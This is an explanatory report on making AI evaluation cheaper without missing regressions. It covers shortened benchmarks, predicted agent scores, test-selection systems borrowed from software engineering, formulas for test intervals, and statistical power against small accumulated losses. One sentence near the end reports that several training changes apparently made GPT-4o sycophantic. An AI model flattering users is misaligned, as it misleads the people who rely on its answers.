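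The theory also helps the team choose questions. A question's information about ability is a² × P × (1 − P), where a is the question's discrimination and P is the model's chance of answering correctly. For a given discrimination, a question the model has a 50% chance of getting right gives the most information, about 13 times as much as one it has a 98% chance of getting right. If questions overlap, the total information grows more slowly than the number of questions, so the essay *Enough is enough* scales the total down when models' results on different questions are related for reasons other than ability.

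*Coarse-to-fine evaluation* saves money by testing weak candidates less thoroughly. For example, a team might have 16 candidates and a full test of 10,000 questions. It gives 200 questions to all 16 candidates, 2,000 to the best four, and all 10,000 to the best two. This takes 31,200 answers instead of 160,000. But the standard error in the first round is about 3 points, so a candidate with a small real advantage could be eliminated before the longer tests. The team also gets no full-test scores for the rejected candidates, which it would need to check the short test.

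These methods have greatly reduced the computation needed for static benchmarks. Hugging Face reports that researchers cut the computation for HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models, then designed a coarse-to-fine version called Flash-HELM. tinyBenchmarks used item response theory to reduce MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2%. That is accurate enough to place a model on a public leaderboard, where models often differ by many points, but not to tell a team whether its latest change lowered the model's score by one point.

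### When the new model is better than the old ones

Methods that learn from earlier models can fail when a new model is different. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, usually with 50 questions per model. In one experiment, they divided the models at random into a group for fitting the method and a group for testing it. In another, they fitted the method on the weaker half of the models and tested it on the best 30%. The average errors, in percentage points, included these:

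| Method | New models similar to old ones | New models better than old ones |
|---|---|---|
| Random subset, simple average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random subset, regression on old models' results | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Anchor items, weighted by group size | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Anchor items with item response theory | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Random subset with a corrected prediction | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regression was among the best methods for familiar models but among the worst for better ones. Only the method in the bottom row beat the simple average in both experiments. It uses earlier models' results to predict the new model's result on every question, then corrects the total by the prediction error on the 50 questions the new model answered. Doubling the random subset to 100 questions worked about as well, with errors of 3.3 and 3.1 points, and needs no data from other models.

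The learned methods suit the development loop because a new version usually resembles its predecessor. But a change that damages one ability also makes the new version less like the old ones, so the prediction may be least accurate when the team most needs it.

The same difficulty affects attempts to skip whole benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with no score available for 77% of the model-benchmark pairs. Two numbers per model accounted for most of the differences in scores. The paper's program, BenchPress, estimates those numbers from a few of a model's known scores and uses them to predict the rest. With results from five benchmarks, it predicted a model's other scores with a median error of 3.9 points, or 4.6 points with a cheaper set of five.

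An error of 4 points is larger than the effect of most single changes. The method also assumes that a model's strengths and weaknesses follow the usual pattern. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that running a benchmark can still show where a model fails and how it handles new kinds of data. A developer could run the real benchmark occasionally and investigate if the score is far from the prediction.

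### Shortening agent tests and tests that train models

Ndzomga applied the idea of informative questions to eight agent benchmarks, keeping only tasks with past success rates between 30% and 70%. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks from seven of the benchmarks, making them 1.8 to 3.3 times smaller (Hugging Face reports 2 to 3.5 times). For the six of those seven with known prices, the median cost of testing one agent fell from about $720 to $280. The method did not work for the eighth, a scientific programming benchmark, because only four of its 65 tasks were in that range.

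The short tests were better at ranking agents than at predicting their scores. For agents with an unfamiliar scaffold, the best selection method for each benchmark ranked an average of 90% of pairs correctly. The R² for predicted scores was 0.65, compared with 0.90 when the data included other agents with the same scaffold. Even the ranking results are somewhat inflated, because the same runs counted towards both the short and the full score.

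Larger savings on agent tasks may be possible. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (November 2026) introduces a benchmark with a short version that needs 17% of the full version's runs. Among 24 entries, the short version ranked about 97% of pairs in the same order as the full one. The researchers had picked its 40 tasks to reproduce the full scores, but they found that any balanced selection of that size kept most of the order.

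Tests that train models are much harder to shorten, because they evaluate the trained model, and stopping training early produces a different one. Hugging Face found no general method for shortening them, only workarounds that narrow what they measure. NAS-Bench-101 used over 100 years of processor time to train many network designs in advance so that other researchers could look up the results, but it helps only with the designs it includes. OpenAI made a version of PaperBench that costs about $4,200, but it doesn't run the agent's code, so it can't show whether the code reproduces the paper's results. A developer can also train a smaller model instead, but this introduces ranking errors.

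### Replacing agent tasks with cheaper ones

PACE, the method that Song and colleagues developed, predicts agents' scores from static questions. They had results for 14 models on 19 static benchmarks and four agent benchmarks. For each agent benchmark, PACE selects 100 questions on which success tends to go with success as an agent. It picks some of them for that reason alone and others because they also capture broad differences between models. It then fits a formula that turns a model's results on the 100 questions into a predicted agent score. To test the method, the researchers left out one model at a time, selected the questions using the other 13, and predicted the missing model's score:

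| Agent benchmark | Average error (points) | Correlation with true scores | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research with tools) | 5.8 | 0.78 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 2.1 | 0.61 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (software repair with images) | 2.2 | 0.80 | 85% |
| SWT-bench (writing software tests) | 5.1 | 0.78 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.74 | 84% |

Achieving this accuracy cost less than 1% as much as the full agent evaluation. But a low error doesn't always mean that the method can tell models apart. SWE-bench Verified has the smallest error and the weakest correlation, which suggests that the models' true scores were close together, so predicting the average score for every model would probably have come fairly close too. Eleven of the 14 models also had a close relative in the data, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Song and colleagues warn that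 errors may grow for models unlike those in the data and recommend updating it periodically.

PACE would also make a poor training target because of the questions it uses. To predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, which involves only text, PACE relied heavily on visual puzzles because they separated the leading models well. Training a model on visual puzzles could raise its predicted score without making it better at repairing software. Song and colleagues suggest using PACE to monitor checkpoints during training, but they tested it only on finished models.

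In *EVALBUILDER* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote new benchmarks instead of selecting existing questions. Each of five agents had up to 16 hours to write about 50 tasks and a scoring program. Each benchmark was meant to rank ten models in the same order as an expensive one, either SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. The agents could see the results of seven models and test their drafts on those models. The researchers kept the other three hidden for the final check.

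The best of the new benchmarks ranked 69% of model pairs correctly for Terminal-Bench and 62% for SWE-bench Verified. Five of the ten benchmarks scored below 50%. Ties counted as mistakes, which lowers the figures a little. One benchmark by DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked 70% of the pairs of visible models correctly, but only 14% of the pairs that included a hidden one. Ten models make at most 45 pairs, so all these percentages are imprecise. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the new benchmarks are far from reliable substitutes. They estimated the time savings but didn't measure them directly. The agents included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have overtaken, so another attempt might go better.

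### Repeated runs and token limits

Many agent benchmarks save money by running each task once. This gives a fair estimate of the average success rate but not of consistency. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark in which an agent's success rate was 60% on a single run but 25% when it had to succeed on all eight runs. If the agent had a 60% chance of success on every run of every task, it would pass only 1.7% of tasks all eight times, whereas if it always completed the same 60% of tasks, it would pass 60% all eight times. One run per task can't distinguish these cases. Repeating the whole Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000.

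Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, tried to measure how well one run predicts the results of several. They simulated eight runs for each of 30 combinations of task and agent. The score from one run had a rank correlation of only 0.42 with the chance of at least one complete success in five attempts. They conclude that one run is not enough, but this result is weak evidence for that. The data are all simulated, and the published averages imply that only two of the 30 combinations had any successful run. With the other 28 tied at zero, even a one-run score that ranked the two successful combinations highest would have had a correlation of only about 0.43.

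The customer-service result is a better reason to repeat runs, but a team doesn't have to repeat every task. For a fixed number of runs, covering as many tasks as possible gives the most precise average, and repeating a random sample of them is enough for a rough estimate of consistency.

Limiting how many tokens an agent may use on each task also saves money, but it can hide much of what the agent can do. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports raising the limit on its cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. The length of task that the leading models could complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours of skilled human work to 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

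Low token limits can also distort comparisons between versions. Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones, and AISI estimated about 60% faster progress at the higher limit. A team with a low limit could reject a version that is better at long tasks. But extra tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual limit. AISI found the largest gains on tasks where agents can check their own work, for example by running code.

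Ord says that METR, an independent evaluator, runs agents until their performance stops improving, whatever the cost. Most teams couldn't do this for every change, but they could occasionally run a small sample of long tasks at several budgets and raise their usual budget if scores keep climbing beyond it.

### What a smaller test can miss

A short test that ranks models correctly may still give the wrong absolute score. This matters for a gate, which usually has a fixed threshold. If a model must complete at least 90% of a set of tasks before release, developers need to know its actual score, not just that it beats its predecessor. Ndzomga advises against reporting raw scores from the shortened benchmarks and recommends full runs after a large jump in ability.

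Short tests can also leave out tasks that would reveal a new kind of failure. A task that every earlier model completed doesn't help to rank them, so a method that selects informative tasks will discard it, even though a new version's failure on that task would show a regression. This could matter for safety. In the November benchmark of agents as teammates, at least 95% of the entries passed each of 28 tasks, and 26 of those tested whether an agent resists unsafe pressure or reports misconduct. Keeping only tasks with success rates between 30% and 70% would have removed all 28. The benchmark's own short version avoids this problem by including five tasks from each of its eight areas.

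A good average can also hide losses on individual tasks. AISI reports that newer models did better overall than their predecessors but worse on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set. A subset with a tenth of the tasks would leave out most of these losses, so the team would not know which abilities had declined.

Rare failures are the hardest to detect with a small test. If a failure has probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the usual upper limit, with 95% confidence, on the failure rate after n trials without a failure:

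upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

If 100 trials produce no failures, that shows only that the failure rate is probably below about 3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a test with 100 trials has a 90% chance of finding no failures, yet a product that handles a million requests a day would fail on about 1,000 of them.

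At Claude Sonnet 4.5 prices, 30,000 trials would cost about $120 with short programming questions and $36,000 with software repairs. A team can find rare failures more cheaply by searching for inputs likely to cause them. But this doesn't show how often the failures happen in ordinary use, because the inputs are no longer a random sample.

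## Deciding how often to run each test

Software companies have studied how often to run tests for much longer than AI developers have. They practise *continuous integration*, in which programmers merge their changes into a shared body of code many times a day and computers test the result automatically. In *Advances in Continuous Integration Testing @Google*, slides from about 2017, Micco reports that Google ran tests 150 million times a day and that 99.8% of those runs gave the same result as before. Google could have skipped those runs without losing anything, but nobody could tell in advance which runs they would be.

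### The price of running a test and the price of skipping it

Microsoft researchers designed a system called THEO to make this choice by comparing costs. Herzig, Greiler and colleagues (2015), in *The Art of Testing Less without Sacrificing Quality*, describe the two costs that THEO estimates before each scheduled run:

cost of running = minutes of machine time × $0.03 + chance of a false alarm × $9.60

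cost of skipping = chance of finding a defect × $4.20 × hours of delay × number of engineers affected

A false alarm is a test failure that isn't caused by a defect in the code. Having an engineer inspect a failure costs $9.60 on average. A defect that stays in the code costs an average of $4.20 per engineer per hour. THEO calculates the chance that a test will find a defect and the chance that it will raise a false alarm from the test's past runs. If a test has found 7 defects and raised 4 false alarms in 100 runs, the chances are 7% and 4%.

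Suppose this test takes 10 minutes and a missed defect would affect 10 engineers for 5 hours. Running the test costs $0.68 and skipping it costs $14.70, so THEO runs it. If the test had found only 2 defects in 1,000 runs, skipping it would cost $0.42, and THEO would skip it.

THEO can postpone a test but can't drop it. Windows programmers work on *branches*, separate copies of the code, and their changes pass through several branches before reaching the main one. THEO may skip a test on one branch only if the same test will run on the same change later, before the change reaches the main branch. Office has a single branch, so every test runs there at least every third day.

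Herzig and colleagues did not try THEO on live products. They replayed the records of 37 million past test runs, let THEO decide which to skip, and estimated when a later run would have caught each missed defect:

| | Windows | Office | Dynamics (business software) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period replayed | 11 months | 3 months | 12 months |
| Test runs skipped | 40.6% | 34.9% | 50.4% |
| Saving in machine time | $1,568,000 | $77,000 | $20,000 |
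| Saving from fewer false alarms | $62,000 | $105,000 | $2,338,000 |
| Defects that escaped at least one run | 0.2% | 8.7% | 13.4% |
| Cost of those escapes | $12,000 | $75,000 | $310,000 |
| Net saving | $1,617,000 | $106,000 | $2,048,000 |

No escaped Windows defect reached the main branch. That result depends on the replay's assumption that a test which had caught a defect once would catch it again, and on THEO's rules, which forced the test to run again before code reached the main branch. The replay also couldn't show how programmers would have behaved with fewer tests. It may have overstated how long defects went undetected, because it assumed that no other test would catch them sooner.

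Nearly all the savings for Windows came from machine time. Dynamics had quick tests, and almost all of its savings came from engineers no longer investigating false alarms. A test that is cheap to run can therefore still be expensive if it often raises false alarms.

### Predicting which tests will fail

THEO uses only a test's history, while Facebook's system also uses what the programmer has just changed. *Predictive Test Selection* (Machalica, Samylkin and colleagues, 2018) reports that programmers submitted tens of thousands of changes to the company's mobile code every week, and that each could affect around 10,000 tests. The build system, which assembles programs from their parts, already recorded which tests depended on which files. These records ruled out many tests with certainty but still left far too many to run.

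The researchers trained a classifier on three months of results to estimate how likely each remaining test was to fail. Its inputs included the test's recent failure rate, how often programmers had edited the changed files, and how closely the test depended on those files. The system ran fewer than a third of the tests that the build records would have selected, which halved machine costs. It still caught over 95% of individual test failures and over 99.9% of faulty changes.

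The second figure is high partly because one bad change often breaks several tests, and Facebook counted the change as caught if any of them ran. Running only the two tests most likely to fail would have caught about 70% of faulty changes. To measure what the classifier missed, Facebook also ran every affected test on up to a quarter of changes, when its machines would otherwise have been idle. It retrained the classifier every week and checked the new version before using it.

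Google's newer system runs tests at three speeds, as Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction*, describe:

- Before a change enters the shared code, Google runs a limited set of tests.
- About every 20 minutes, it runs the tests that a classifier considers most likely to have just broken.
- Every hour or two, it runs all the tests that recent changes could have affected.

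The middle speed is the new one. On three months of production data, running 25% of the tests at that speed caught 85% of the changes that had broken something. A random 25% would have caught 56%, which is more than a quarter because many bad changes break several tests. If a change breaks three tests, a random quarter of all tests has a 58% chance of including at least one of them. The median time to detect a breakage fell from 107 minutes to 37. Kondareddy and colleagues expect further speedups to help less, and suggest that programmers might not notice a drop from half an hour to 10 minutes.

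*Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (2025) reports that another machine-learning method, designed outside the largest companies, made testing 2.8 times as fast in production. Microsoft, Facebook and Google all ran the full set of tests later to catch faults that the selected tests had missed. Facebook did this every few hours and could release only a version of its mobile apps that had passed, so skipping a test there delayed the discovery of a fault but did not let it reach customers. An AI team that copies the selection without the later full run would take a much bigger risk than these companies did.

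### Tests that fail at random

A *flaky test* can both pass and fail on the same code, for example because it depends on the timing of two processes. Micco reports that almost 16% of Google's tests were flaky to some degree, and that flaky tests accounted for 84% of the changes from pass to fail. Google spent between 2% and 16% of its testing compute on re-running them. Its engineers repaired flaky tests about as fast as new ones appeared.

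Small error rates add up when a release depends on many tests. About 1.5% of test runs at Google gave a flaky result. If 100 tests each had that chance of failing at random, independently of the others, at least one would fail 78% of the time. This figure is only illustrative, because Google's flaky results were concentrated in a minority of tests.

Both companies dealt with the problem by repeating tests. Facebook re-ran a failed test up to ten times and counted the failure as real only if every attempt failed. By this rule, flaky failures were about four times as common as real ones. When Machalica and colleagues trained a classifier without separating the two, it predicted flaky failures better than real ones, so its apparent success rate was too high.

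Repetition is also important for AI tests, but the ten-attempt rule would be a mistake. An ordinary program should give the same result every time, so one success on a retry suggests that the first failure was noise. A language model's answers normally vary, and how often it fails is part of its quality. If a model's success rate on a task falls from 95% to 60%, the chance of ten failures in a row is still only about 1 in 10,000, so a team following Facebook's rule would almost always dismiss this serious regression as flakiness.

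A better approach is to compare success rates. In 20 attempts by each version, the old one would typically succeed 19 times and the new one 12 times, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from January 2026, also recommends several trials of each task. AI tests can still be flaky, for instance when a website that an agent needs is temporarily down, and in those cases retrying is the right response.

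### Whether late discovery costs more

The case for frequent testing depends on how much a delay in finding a fault adds to the cost of fixing it. Textbooks have long taught that this cost rises steeply over time, by up to 100-fold before a large program is delivered. The usual explanation is that one wrong sentence in the requirements can lead to hundreds of lines of wrong code.

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, found that nearly every citation for this belief led back to a 1981 book or related works by the same author, Barry Boehm. They then examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, whose programmers had logged their working time to the minute. The median time to find, fix and check a fault was:

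| Stage at which the fault arose | First review | Unit test | Integration test | System test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 min | 10 min | 33 min | 24 min |
| Design | 11 min | 11 min | 17 min | 13 min |
| Code | 10 min | 12 min | 14 min | 13 min |

Integration tests check several components together, and system tests check the whole program. Repair times varied so widely that none of the differences in the table was statistically significant. Menzies and colleagues found a significant increase only for faults from the planning stage, which took 8 minutes to fix at the first review and 24 in unit testing.

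The study is good evidence against a universal 100-fold increase, but weaker evidence that delay never matters. The typical project had six people and lasted two months, and all 171 projects used a development method with careful reviews at every stage. The data also stop at delivery. At an earlier workshop, participants from IBM and Toshiba reported that faults in large projects cost over 100 times as much to fix after delivery, but they did not publish the underlying data.

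In *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, Jones finds that the time to fix a fault rose moderately with delay in one safety-critical project with 7,000 recorded faults. It grew roughly with the square root of the number of stages between the fault's creation and its discovery, so a fault found four stages later took about twice as long to fix as one found one stage later. Jones adds that finding a fault early can itself be expensive, since people may be unwilling to read a requirements document closely but happy to try a working program.

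These studies measure the work of repairing a fault, whereas THEO's cost of delay is mostly the disruption to everyone who works with the faulty code in the meantime. In AI, a fault that takes little work to repair can still cause enormous disruption. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) describes an example from the training of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters from Hugging Face. After 1 trillion tokens of training, the developers noticed that the model was doing worse than expected. Their software divided the model's calculations among several GPUs and had given each GPU the same random seed, when each needed its own. The correction was tiny, but they had to restart the whole training run.

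### Calculating an interval

A simple model can turn these costs into a schedule. Suppose a team runs a test after every k changes. Each run costs C, and each change has a probability p of introducing a fault that the test would find. Each fault costs D for every further change the team makes before finding it. Since a fault is equally likely to arise anywhere in the interval, it remains for about k ÷ 2 changes on average:

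cost per change = C ÷ k + p × D × k ÷ 2

The first part falls as the interval gets longer and the second part rises. Their sum is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

best k = √(2 × C ÷ (p × D))

In this illustrative table, p is 0.02, so one change in 50 introduces a fault:

| Price of the test | Best interval if delay costs $500 per change | Best interval if delay costs $5,000 per change |
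|---|---|---|
| $5 | Every change | Every change |
| $700 | 12 changes | 4 changes |
| $2,000 | 20 changes | 6 changes |
| $40,000 | 89 changes | 28 changes |

The frequency of a test falls with the square root of its cost, so expensive tests take up more of the budget. The $2,000 test costs 400 times as much as the $5 test but runs a twentieth as often in the middle column, so it costs $100 per change compared with $5. If all the tests were equally likely to find something, a team that gave each one an equal share of its budget would run the expensive ones too rarely.

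The interval doesn't have to be exact. At $500 per change, running the $2,000 test every 20 changes costs a total of $200 per change, and running it every 10 or every 40 costs $250. Larger errors matter more, since running it on every change would cost about $2,000 per change and running it every 200 would cost $1,010.

This is reassuring because p is hard to estimate. Suppose a team found one fault in 50 past changes and concluded that p was 2%. The true value could easily be 10%, in which case the best interval would be 9 changes instead of 20. Keeping the interval at 20 would then cost 34% more than necessary, which is tolerable given that the estimate of p was off by a factor of five.

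For a slow test, p should include only the faults that the team's cheaper tests would miss. If a fast measure catches 80% of the faults that the $2,000 test is meant to detect, p for that test falls from 0.02 to 0.004, and the best interval rises from 20 changes to 45. A fast measure that is unrelated to the property the slow test measures leaves p at 0.02, however well it performs on other properties. Better fast measures can therefore save money on slow tests, but only for the properties they predict.

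C should include the cost of false alarms, as it does in THEO. If the $5 test raises a false alarm in 5% of runs, and each false alarm wastes $400 of staff time, a run costs $25 on average, and the test should run every two changes instead of every change. Making the test more reliable would save far more than making it cheaper, because false alarms account for $20 of the $25.

A test that misses faults at random should run more often than a perfect test that costs the same. If the $2,000 test has only a 50% chance of detecting a fault each time, faults remain for longer, and the best interval falls from 20 changes to about 12. Running the test more often helps only when each run has a new chance of detecting the fault. More runs will not reveal a fault that none of the questions cover, and losses too small for one test to detect need other methods.

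For a long training run, the team can measure the interval in days. Training Ai2's 32-billion-parameter model took 45 days and cost about $2 million, or about $44,000 a day. If each day carries a 1% chance of a fault that forces the team to return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the training since then, a $2,000 test should run every three days. But a mistake in the set-up, like SmolLM3's, is there from the first day, so the team should also run extra tests soon after the start.

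Some guidance for users of AI agents already follows a similar pattern. Anthropic's *continuous evals in ci*, part of an online course, advises running a set of tests whenever someone changes the agent's configuration, such as its prompt or underlying model. It adds that some teams may prefer a fixed schedule. Under the formula, testing after each change suits tests that use few resources, and a fixed schedule suits those that use many.

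### What does not carry over from ordinary software

THEO's use of past failures would be dangerous for some AI tests. After a trial period of 50 runs, THEO gives a test that has never found a defect a 0% chance of finding one and skips it wherever THEO's rules allow. Yet a test with a chance as high as about 6% per run could plausibly find nothing in 50 runs. Micco reports that only 1.23% of Google's tests found a breakage in a month, so clean records are normal. *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (2026) addresses how to select tests without a record of past failures.

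Many of the most important AI tests, such as whether a model gives instructions for making a weapon, are ones a model should pass every time. Anthropic recommends keeping difficult tests after an agent reliably passes them. They can move to a regression set that runs continuously and should have a pass rate near 100%. Tests like these would be among the first dropped under THEO's rule.

THEO also treats all defects as equally severe. Herzig and colleagues argue that nobody can predict a defect's severity before it occurs, and that any defect that makes these tests fail is serious because it stops work on a branch. The second reason does not apply to AI, where one test may detect a small loss in trivia knowledge and another a tendency to reveal users' private data. The first reason is less of an obstacle, since a team knows what kind of fault each test is meant to detect and can estimate D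 for that kind.

Suppose a company sends every change directly to its users, and a privacy fault would cost $1 million for each further change made before someone found it. Even if only 1 change in 10,000 causes such a fault, a $2,000 privacy test should run every 6 changes. The interval would be the same for a fault that is 200 times as common but costs $5,000 per change. If the company instead tests every version thoroughly before release, the fault never reaches users, so D includes only the cost of repeating work and the same test could run much less often during development.

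AI teams also have less information for predicting which tests a change might affect. A software team can use build records to prove that a change to one file cannot affect a particular test. Neural networks have no such records, and new training data can alter any of their behaviours. For example, OpenAI's reward for a playful style led to mentions of goblins in answers that were not meant to be playful. Google also had about 20,000 harmful changes from three months to train its classifier on, more than most AI teams would see in years.

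Expert judgement can partly replace such data. If a team changes a model's attention mechanism, it has good reason to run its test on long documents early. Suppose that test costs $2,000 and is not due for another 10 changes, and that a fault costs $5,000 for each change it goes undetected. Waiting would then cost $50,000 if there is a fault, so running the test now is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above about 4%. The regular schedule is still necessary because experts will not foresee every side effect.

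Finding the change that caused a fault takes further test runs. Software teams often use *bisection*, in which they test the version halfway through the interval, see which half contains the change, and repeat. This takes four or five tests for 20 changes. Google automates a more elaborate version that allows for flaky tests. Kondareddy and colleagues manually checked over 250 of its conclusions and found five wrong.

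Bisection is cheap if the team has saved a version after every change, which is usually possible with prompts. It is much more expensive if several changes to the training data went into one model, because the team must train a new model for each step. If each new model costs $7,000, as Ai2's test of a whole data mix does, and testing it costs another $2,000, four or five steps would cost $36,000 to $45,000 and take one to two weeks. Adding this expense to the illustrative model reduces the best interval between tests from 20 changes to about 7, because a shorter interval leaves fewer changes to search.

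Even then, bisection may not trace the problem to a single change. In OlmPool, design choices that did little damage alone did much more in combination, and OpenAI suspected that several changes had jointly made GPT-4o sycophantic. If two changes are harmful only together, removing either one fixes the problem, and the team has to decide which one to remove.

Later work can also depend on the fault. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes how the developers of SmolLM3 tested changes one at a time, adding each successful change to the baseline for the next test. This makes the effect of each change easier to measure. But if an early change does hidden damage, the team chooses all the later ones using a damaged model, and some of those choices may be wrong for a healthy one. Removing the fault could then mean repeating the later tests too.

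The cost of a fault might therefore grow faster than linearly with the delay. If it grew with the square of the delay, and the average cost at an interval of 20 changes were the same as before, the best interval would be about 16, which is a fairly small adjustment. A larger problem is that the cost can jump, for example when a team finalizes the architecture, starts a long training run or publishes a model for download. Hugging Face recommends repeating small trials at the model's full size if the team can afford it, because the results may not hold at that size.

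A team should run the relevant slow tests just before each of these moments, even if they are not yet due under the formula. It can also add a test early in a long run, when stopping would waste less money. In OlmPool, the design that was weaker on long documents was already recognisable 7% of the way through pre-training. On a $2 million run, abandoning the design at that point would waste about $140,000, whereas discovering the problem at the end could mean spending the $2 million again.

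## Catching small losses that add up

Running a test more often doesn't help if each loss is too small for it to detect. Suppose a model answers 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly, and each of the next 40 changes lowers its score by 0.2 percentage points. The model ends at 72%, but a team that compared each version only with the previous one might never have seen a convincing drop.

### How small a drop a benchmark can detect

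A benchmark's questions are only a sample of all those a developer could have asked, so every score has a standard error, and so does the difference between two scores. Two more terms describe what a test can detect:

- *Power* is the chance that a test detects a loss of a given size that has really happened.
- The *smallest detectable difference* is the smallest loss that a test detects with a chosen power, usually 80%.

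For a test that looks only for declines and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed,

smallest detectable difference = (1.64 + 0.84) × standard error of the difference

When a change has no real effect, the measured score still drops by more than 1.64 standard errors 5% of the time, so the team ignores any smaller drop. With this threshold, the team detects a true loss of about 2.5 standard errors 80% of the time.

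The standard error of the difference depends on whether both versions answer the same questions:

different questions: √(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

same questions: √(d ÷ n)

Here n is the number of questions each version answers, p is the accuracy, and d is the share of questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. Using the same questions gives a smaller error because a question that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other, so an unlucky choice of questions lowers both scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this *paired comparison* wherever possible, since it improves precision at no cost. In the illustrative case, the team would need these numbers of questions:

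| Loss to detect | Share of questions on which the versions disagree | Different questions | Same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6% | 20,000 | 3,700 |
| 0.2 points (one change) | 6% | 500,000 | 93,000 |
| 8 points (all 40 changes) | 15% | 350 | 140 |

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) turns paired comparison into a simple test that counts only the questions on which the two versions disagree. If neither version is better, each disagreement is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. For example, if 1,000 questions produce 38 losses and 22 gains, the score has fallen by 1.6 points, and chance alone would produce at least 38 losses in those 60 disagreements about 3% of the time.

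Kübler and colleagues tried the test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with about 25,000 questions. Running the same model again changed the result on 1.3% of the questions, and using a different type of chip changed it on 2.7%, but neither raised an alarm. Using 8-bit numbers for attention and its stored data lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, which the test clearly detected. It also detected a 0.3-point drop in a 70-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 questions. That result is less certain, because they counted a drop as detected if any one of three related tests raised an alarm. By the formula, a test with that many questions has 80% power only for drops of about 0.36 points or more, and it would miss a 0.2-point drop more than half the time.

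Many benchmarks are less precise than the formulas suggest. The reading test DROP has many questions about each passage, so the answers are not independent. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error of a score tripled, as if the test had only a ninth as many questions. Asking each question several times can improve precision if a model's answers vary. In Miller's example with 198 questions, asking each one ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

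Small agent benchmarks can be even noisier. In *Trace Evolution Bench* (2026), an unchanged agent scored 35%, 32.5%, 27.5% and 45% in four successive passes. In another series, the benchmark's automatic regression check rejected an unchanged agent.

### Comparing with an old version

Suppose the team in the illustrative case uses 1,000 questions and compares each version with the previous one. It has an 8% chance of detecting each loss, hardly more than the 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the 40 will raise an alarm. But that chance would be 87% even if nothing had got worse, so the team would learn very little from an alarm.

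A frozen reference lets the losses accumulate until they are easy to detect. After 40 changes, about 140 questions are enough to detect the total loss of 8 points. Comparing each version with the previous one and adding up the 40 results would work much less well if the team used new questions each time. The total would have a standard error of 4.9 points, so even 40,000 questions would reveal the loss only about half the time. A single comparison with the frozen version on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.2 points and would almost never miss it.

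The calculation assumes that the first and last versions disagree on 15% of the questions, and the true figure could be higher. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, gave two pairs of successive models 2,000 questions, ten times each. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 overall, but it did better on 11.0% of the questions and worse on 10.3%. Qwen 3 gained 2.8 points over Qwen 2.5, doing better on 15.3% and worse on 12.7%. Some of these changes are probably due to chance. Cacioli counts a shift of two answers in ten as reliable, but if each model has a 50% chance of getting a question right, luck alone produces a shift at least that large about half the time.

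The conclusion hardly depends on the 15%. Even if the first and last versions succeeded independently of each other, they would disagree on only 37% of the questions, and about 360 questions would be enough.

There is little direct evidence that frozen references help AI developers. *MedAdaptAgent* (2026) tested rules for updating medical imaging models at new hospitals. Comparing each proposed update with the original model, instead of choosing the highest score, reduced harmful replacements from 13 to 9 in 52 decisions. That is a difference of only four decisions, so the main case for frozen references is still the arithmetic of how small losses add up.

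### Biocreep in clinical trials

Medical researchers have worried for years about the same problem, which they call *biocreep*. A *non-inferiority trial* tests whether a new treatment is worse than an existing one by no more than a set margin. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, explain that a slightly worse treatment can pass such a trial and become the standard for the next one. After several rounds, the accepted treatment may be much less effective than the original.

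A strict margin in each trial is not enough to prevent small losses from adding up. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, regulators typically want a margin that preserves at least half the effect of the existing treatment. In the worst case, three successive treatments could each keep half of their predecessor's effect, leaving an eighth of the original. *A victim of its own progress*, which concerns drugs for preventing migraine, recommends basing margins partly on the older trials that compared the standard drug with a placebo, which work like a frozen reference.

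Poor measurement makes biocreep more likely because it can make a loss look smaller, which helps a change pass a test meant to show there was no loss. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of accepting an inferior one can rise from 2.5% to 8–10%, because switching makes the two groups more alike. Faulty questions have a similar effect on a benchmark. If both versions fail a fifth of the questions because the answer key is wrong, a 1-point loss looks like a 0.8-point loss.

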